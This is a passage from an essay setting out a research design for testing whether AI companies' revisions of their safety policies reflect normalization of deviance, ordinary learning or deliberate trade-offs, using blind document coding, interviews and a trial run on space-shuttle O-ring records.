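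Kunda (2013), in *Reflections on becoming an ethnographer*, argues that ethnographers interpret what they see with resources built up over a lifetime, far beyond their training in social theory. Gusterson said he studied Livermore partly because he had been an antinuclear protester, according to MIT News. Someone who studies an AI lab will probably have a view about whether anyone should be building such systems. She can't get rid of it, but before she begins she can write down what she expects to find and later let readers compare that with what she reports.

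### One study worked through

A modest study could start without access to a lab. Barkett and colleagues propose coding successive versions of AI companies' safety documents as stricter or looser, to test whether the changes follow safety information or competitors' moves. If deviance is becoming normal, they expect the language to become more permissive and provisions for adjusting to rivals to become more entrenched.

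Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would be a reasonable choice because the company has revised it several times since first publishing it in September 2023, so a researcher would have more than one revision to explain.

She would first divide each version into separate commitments and record what triggers each one, what the company must then do, who decides and who has to be told. Suppose one version requires outside testers whenever a model can do a week of an expert's research unaided, and the next version raises that threshold to a month. If the company's newest model can do ten days of such work, it would need outside testing under the old rule but not under the new one. That counts as loosening, even if the revised document is longer and sounds more careful.

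Two people should do this coding separately. They should see each pair of passages in random order, without dates, and say which one demands more of the company. A coder who expects drift and knows which passage is later will tend to read every ambiguous change as a retreat. If the coders label each of 100 changes as stricter or looser, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so agreement on 55 would mean that the categories don't work. Contract lawyers who don't follow AI would be better coders than AI researchers, who might recognise the passages.

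The researcher also needs the documents the lab published with each model, because a lab can apply a rule more leniently without rewriting it. A study that compared only versions of the policy could miss a change like Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey to judge Claude Opus 4.6.

Someone who hasn't seen the coding should then draw up a timeline of safety findings and competitive events. Both are so frequent that a revision could easily follow one by coincidence. Suppose rivals release an important model every six weeks, and the researcher counts any release in the 30 days before a revision. A date picked at random would have a 30 in 42 chance, or about 71 percent, of following a release within that period. Even if the company ignored its rivals, there would be about a 19 percent chance that five revisions all did so. She could shorten the period to a week, but a policy takes longer than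 that to write and approve, so she would miss real responses to competitors.

She therefore needs interviews to find out when people began working on each change and why. Four interviews for each of five revisions would make 20, which one researcher could manage in a year. For each change, she should look for someone who drafted it, someone who argued against it, someone who ran the tests it concerned and someone who has since left the company. If the company refuses to cooperate, she can still approach people outside work. Nearly all the new engineers in the Northwestern study were willing to be approached this way.

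Barkett and colleagues suggest using the public statements of people who left AI companies, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, as a second source of evidence, and treating agreement among them as support for the idea that standards are eroding. But people who resign over safety are likely to be worried about it, and they may have discussed their reasons with one another. The only launch-eve engineers the Rogers Commission heard from were those who had opposed the launch. A study of an AI lab would repeat that error if it left out the people who stayed and thought the change was right.

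The researcher should get to know the documents well before doing the interviews, as Vaughan did. She should ask each person to recall how the change came about before showing them the text, and ask for anything written at the time. She should also avoid the phrase "normalization of deviance", because people who work on AI safety may well know the Challenger story and start to tell their own story in its terms.

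### Deciding beforehand what would count

Timing alone can't separate the explanations. If a company lowers a requirement because a rival has released a model without it, Barkett and colleagues would count that towards normalization, even though the staff may know they are accepting more risk. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Using such a clause would be a deliberate choice, closer to what the Commission believed about NASA than to what Vaughan found there.

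The direction of a change is not enough either. A company that learns that a threshold was needlessly strict should loosen it. The researcher should therefore publish her criteria, with a date, before she codes anything. They might look like this:

| Verdict | Pattern in the documents | What interviews and records from the time must show |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | The lab loosens the same limit at least twice, each time after a model has neared or passed it | Staff used the first change to justify the second, and believed each time that the risk was still acceptable |
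| Ordinary learning | The lab tightens or loosens a limit after new safety evidence | The evidence came before any release depended on the change, and staff can name a result that would have made them keep the old limit |
| Neither: deliberate trade-off | The lab loosens a limit after a rival's release or before a commercial deadline | Staff knew that they were accepting more risk and decided to |
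| Neither: housekeeping | The wording changes but the obligation does not | Staff describe a legal or editorial revision |
| Undecided | Any other pattern, or too few changes to tell | Accounts conflict, and nothing written at the time settles the matter |

The condition about timing comes from the O-ring case. Thiokol's first erosion limit looked like learning on paper, but the engineers produced it while the next flight was waiting. The condition is harsh because a deadline can also prompt good analysis, so researchers should record a single late change as undecided. A second late change that relied on the first would be harder to excuse.

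The researcher should judge each changed commitment separately and report every verdict. A lab might change one commitment because it learned more about biological weapons, change another as a deliberate trade-off on outside testing, and drift in how it judges a model's honesty. A single verdict on the whole company would hide these differences and would probably depend on which changed commitment alarmed her most.

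Before using the method on an AI lab, a researcher could test it on the space shuttle. The National Archives hold the documents on the O-rings, and she could request NASA's charts for other parts. She could remove the parts' names, cut the records off at the end of 1985, and give her coders the records for the O-rings and for several parts that never caused an accident. If the coders reported normalization of deviance for every part, she would know that the method can't distinguish dangerous drift from harmless drift, and that she shouldn't use it to predict an AI company's next accident.
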